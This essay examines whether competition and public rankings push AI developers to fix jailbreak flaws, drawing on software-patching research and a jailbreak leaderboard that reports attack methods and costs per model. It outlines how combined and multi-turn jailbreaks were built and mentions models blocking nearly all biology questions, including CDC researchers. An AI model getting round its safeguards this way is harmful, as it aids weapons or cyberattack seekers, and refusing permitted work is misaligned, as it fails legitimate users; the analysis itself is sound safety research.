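A hypothetical developer with 1,000 customers loses 20 of them if its model has a published flaw that a competitor's model lacks, but only two if all the models have the flaw. A stricter filter would prevent these losses but drive away ten other customers by refusing too much. The developer therefore tightens the filter only if a competitor's model lacks the flaw, so each developer may wait for another to fix the flaw first. A public ranking can break this deadlock once one developer has done so, because customers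 can then see which developers haven't.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models how vendors choose when to release software and how much to invest in patching it. Patching costs about the same however many customers receive the patch, so a vendor has a reason to release a buggier product early and patch it once it has more customers. In the model, a monopolist releases a product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. When two firms compete, the one with the more valuable product releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but invests more in patching. Releasing early and patching later suits hosted AI models, which developers can change at any time. However, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) mentions a leading laboratory that delayed a launch until it had stronger biological and cyber safeguards.

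### What happened with software vendors

Software vendors that use the same code often share the same flaws. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) used these shared flaws to separate two kinds of pressure to patch. The first, which brought patches forward by about 24 days, comes from any other vendor with the flaw, even in a different market, because the first vendor to patch it reveals it to attackers. The second, which brought patches forward by 52 days on average, comes from vendors of similar products, because customers can compare their responses and punish the slowest. Vendors that sold more copies of a product also patched it faster, by about 2.5 days for each 10% increase in sales.

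The published version, *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Nandkumar, Arora and colleagues, 2010), also found evidence for both effects. The figures of 24 and 52 days come from the earlier draft because the published abstract gives no number of days.

In *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, Jo (2017) studied 586 web browser flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016 and reached a different conclusion. Patches took 100 days on average, and came about five days sooner when the market had one fewer browser maker. This advantage shrank or reversed when the browser with the flaw was dominant. In one estimate, for browsers with at least 40% of the market, patches took about a fifth longer when there was one fewer competitor. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, reports the same pattern for 2009 to 2018.

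Jo explains this with a model in which browsers are free and users choose by security alone. Each of n firms picks a level of security s, and users who are willing to switch divide themselves among the firms in proportion to s. If the firms all choose the same level, it is

s = √[(1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ]

where B is the share of users who never switch, a is the revenue from each user and φ measures the cost of security. A monopolist invests nothing because its users have nowhere to go. Two firms each invest the most. With eight firms, each invests only about two thirds as much as it would with two, because an improvement wins a smaller slice of the market. If half of all users never switch, every firm invests about 29% less than if they all would.

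Internet Explorer accounts for 441 of the 586 flaws, so the result depends heavily on how Microsoft's speed changed as the number of significant browsers varied between four and eight. Jo also left out flaws that vendors never patched.

She also found that vendors patched about 50 days faster when a flaw became public within the reporting programme's usual time limit. It is impossible to tell how much of that difference came from the deadline, because programmes such as Project Zero also publish once a patch is out. A flaw patched in 30 days may therefore count as disclosed on time because the vendor was quick.

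The two groups mostly measured different things. Arora's group counted vendors with the same flaw, across many markets, from 2000 to 2003, while Jo counted the firms in a single market, whether or not they had the flaw. A vendor may hurry to fix a flaw that a competitor shares and still invest less in security when the market is crowded. Their findings still conflict on whether more competition generally improves security, and Jo's are a good reason not to assume that it does.

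A published jailbreak is closer to the case that Arora's group studied, because one technique often works on several companies' models. The pressure to avoid being the second to fix a flaw is weaker, though, because a developer that repairs a hosted model releases no patch for attackers to study. Even vendors of installed software don't repair shared flaws at the same time. *The Attack of the Clones* examined 80 flaws in code that two applications shared, and found that the patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days.

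### FAR.AI's test of four developers

For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by hiding it in a document that the model is asked to complete. The others strengthen the attack, disguise the text or follow up on the model's first answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tried 1,000 random combinations on each model, plus 500 that an experienced tester had assembled by hand.

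Timm's team used 72 harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per subject and continued only if it worked on at least half. The attack then had to work on half of 24 new requests, and finally on three quarters of all 72. The team calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it passes this last round in at least one subject.

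| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Total | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

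The cost depends on how many attacks an attacker must try before one works. About one in 16 random attacks worked on Grok, and about one in 56 worked on Gemini. The $58 for Grok is therefore less than $4 per attempt, ignoring the team's correction for redundant attacks. An attacker who cared only about cyberattacks could find a universal jailbreak for Grok for $24. These prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would spend. Skill also makes a large difference, since 77% of the expert-guided attacks on Grok were universal jailbreaks.

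The counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. People who checked 600 answers by hand found that the automated graders had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks, so an attack that worked on 90% of requests might score only 69% and not be counted. The graders also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the test measures how often the safeguards failed, not how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

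### Why zero found does not mean zero exist

If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Among 100 million combinations, that still allows as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 figure is a lower limit, so an attacker using this method would probably have to spend at least that much, and perhaps far more. The count also leaves out partial successes, such as an attack that unlocks half the requests in a subject.

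The team also left out attacks that repeatedly adjust a prompt based on the model's answers. These take more resources but can work better on well-defended models. The UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI's search found none. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that the institute's testers had jailbroken every frontier model they tried, although improved safeguards had made this much harder.

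Other tests rank the models differently. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a test of 15 models against single prompts and longer conversations in which the attacker adapts. Anthropic's models failed on only a few per cent of single prompts but on 11% to 16% of the longer attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate in conversations, about 8%. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 88% of conversations, but turning on its reasoning mode roughly halved that rate. A developer that does badly in one ranking can therefore often point to another, and buyers need to know which settings the testers used.

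### The same published techniques, with different results

FAR.AI took most of its techniques from papers and forums that all four developers could read. If publishing a technique were enough to make developers defend against it, the four models should have done about equally well.

Timm and colleagues attribute the difference to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. Anthropic introduced its constitutional classifiers with Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered safeguards with ChatGPT Agent that July. The companies' previous models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also produced no universal jailbreaks in the test, so these defences were in place before the leaderboard existed. Google and xAI could read about the methods, since FAR.AI based its minimum standard on publicly described defences that other developers already used. Building such defences can still take a long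 time, and Google had argued that addressing jailbreaks requires long-term work.

Private testing may have helped the two stronger developers more than publicity did. According to Davies, the British institute worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its classifiers. The teams found attacks, reported them and worked together on fixes. But the private reports may not explain why these developers' safeguards are stronger, because a company that spends heavily on safeguards is also more likely to invite testers in.

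FAR.AI rewrote most of the published attacks before using them because it expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts that circulated widely. The team didn't report a comparison with the originals, so that blocking remains an assumption. But the rewritten attacks worked on Gemini and Grok, as one would expect if Google and xAI had made only cosmetic fixes. The result doesn't show whether developers have dealt with harmful requests in verse, since verse isn't among the kinds of technique listed in FAR.AI's summary.

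The ranking also didn't measure over-refusal, so a model that refused every question would have tied for first. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, when Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology questions, which must have made a universal biology jailbreak harder to find. But Opus 4.8 also withstood the testing with a much smaller safety margin, so a model didn't need to be that strict to do well.

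xAI did improve in one subject. The expert-guided attacks found ten universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects Grok 4.5 had as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The leaderboard can't have caused this improvement, because FAR.AI published it on 29 July, after testing both models.

An earlier FAR.AI test, which allows a clearer before-and-after comparison, measured whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation without being jailbroken. FAR.AI gave the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that newer versions of all three companies' models then made far fewer attempts, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested the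 next models. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with almost no requests on extreme topics, but Google's improvement had not carried over to Gemini 3 Pro, which complied with nearly all the requests in the test.

### After the ranking

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Neither Google nor xAI is known to have announced a change in response. The companies may have quietly fixed some of the jailbreaks, but only repeating the test on their later models could confirm that.

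Grok had already ranked low elsewhere. In July 2026, F5 Labs (2026), the research group of the security company F5, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 93.08 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25. Grok 4.5 entered F5 Labs' August list at the bottom, and Fable 5 entered at the top. A month is too short to judge whether a ranking leads developers to improve their safeguards, but Google had seven months. F5 Labs (2025) scored Gemini 3 at only about 50 in December 2025, up from the low 40s for earlier versions, and FAR.AI still broke Gemini 3.1 Pro cheaply seven months later.

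Late in 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers newer models. Its co-founder Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on suffixes, hopes it will start a "race to the top", according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection, which succeeded 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. In the same test, prompt injection succeeded 64.7% of the time against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports.

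Google may have improved all its safeguards by then. Or it may work harder on prompt injection than on jailbreaks, because prompt injection hurts its own customers. The tracker's results don't show which explanation is right, because the tracker didn't repeat FAR.AI's jailbreak test.

### How competitors treat each other's flaws

Software companies have long looked for flaws in each other's products, as Google's Project Zero does. AI developers have no comparable routine for jailbreaks. Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows why such a routine might be useful. A company that sells its own models has the skill and a reason to test a competitor's models, even if it has invested in that competitor.

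In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results. Such testing makes it harder for either company to choose only flattering tests. But it depends on both companies agreeing, and the developer with the weakest safeguards has the most reason to decline. An independent ranking can include that developer anyway, as long as the testers can buy access to its model.

Developers also publish safety scores when they launch a model. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* criticizes them for usually comparing the new model with their own previous one. This comparison can show buyers that a model has improved, but not whether a competitor's is safer. Grok's biology result would have looked like a success if it had appeared on its own in a launch document.

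Sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum could help a slower developer catch up. Membership alone was evidently not enough for Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro failed FAR.AI's test. Sharing may also reduce the advantage a developer gets from better safeguards, but it is still worth doing for severe jailbreaks, because an attacker refused by one model can move on to another.

### Whether customers or investors punish a weak model

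Competition puts pressure on developers only if customers care about the ranking. F5 Labs found that the leading models were becoming more alike in capability but not in security. In principle, this should make security matter more to buyers, because they would give up less capability by switching to a more secure model. But buyers also consider price and how well a model fits the software they already use, and a company that uses a model for accounting may not care whether it will discuss explosives.

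Share prices are of little use for measuring this. Telang and Wattal detected a fall in software vendors' share prices when the vendors announced flaws, but the value of a company as large as Google's parent depends on much more than how Gemini handles jailbreaks. A better test would compare business customers' spending before and after a ranking, and account for new models and price cuts, which are frequent enough to hide a small effect.

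Large buyers could apply pressure more directly by setting a minimum standard. FAR.AI suggests that governments make its standard a condition of public contracts. A developer that failed to meet it would lose those sales, even if most other customers ignored the ranking. Amy Chang of Cisco, which ran the test of 15 models, told Help Net Security that buyers should ask how a model holds up when an attacker keeps adapting. Contracts could also require developers to answer that question.

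Such a contract would also need to limit wrongly refused requests. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A health agency that chose its model using only FAR.AI's table could end up with one its scientists can't use.
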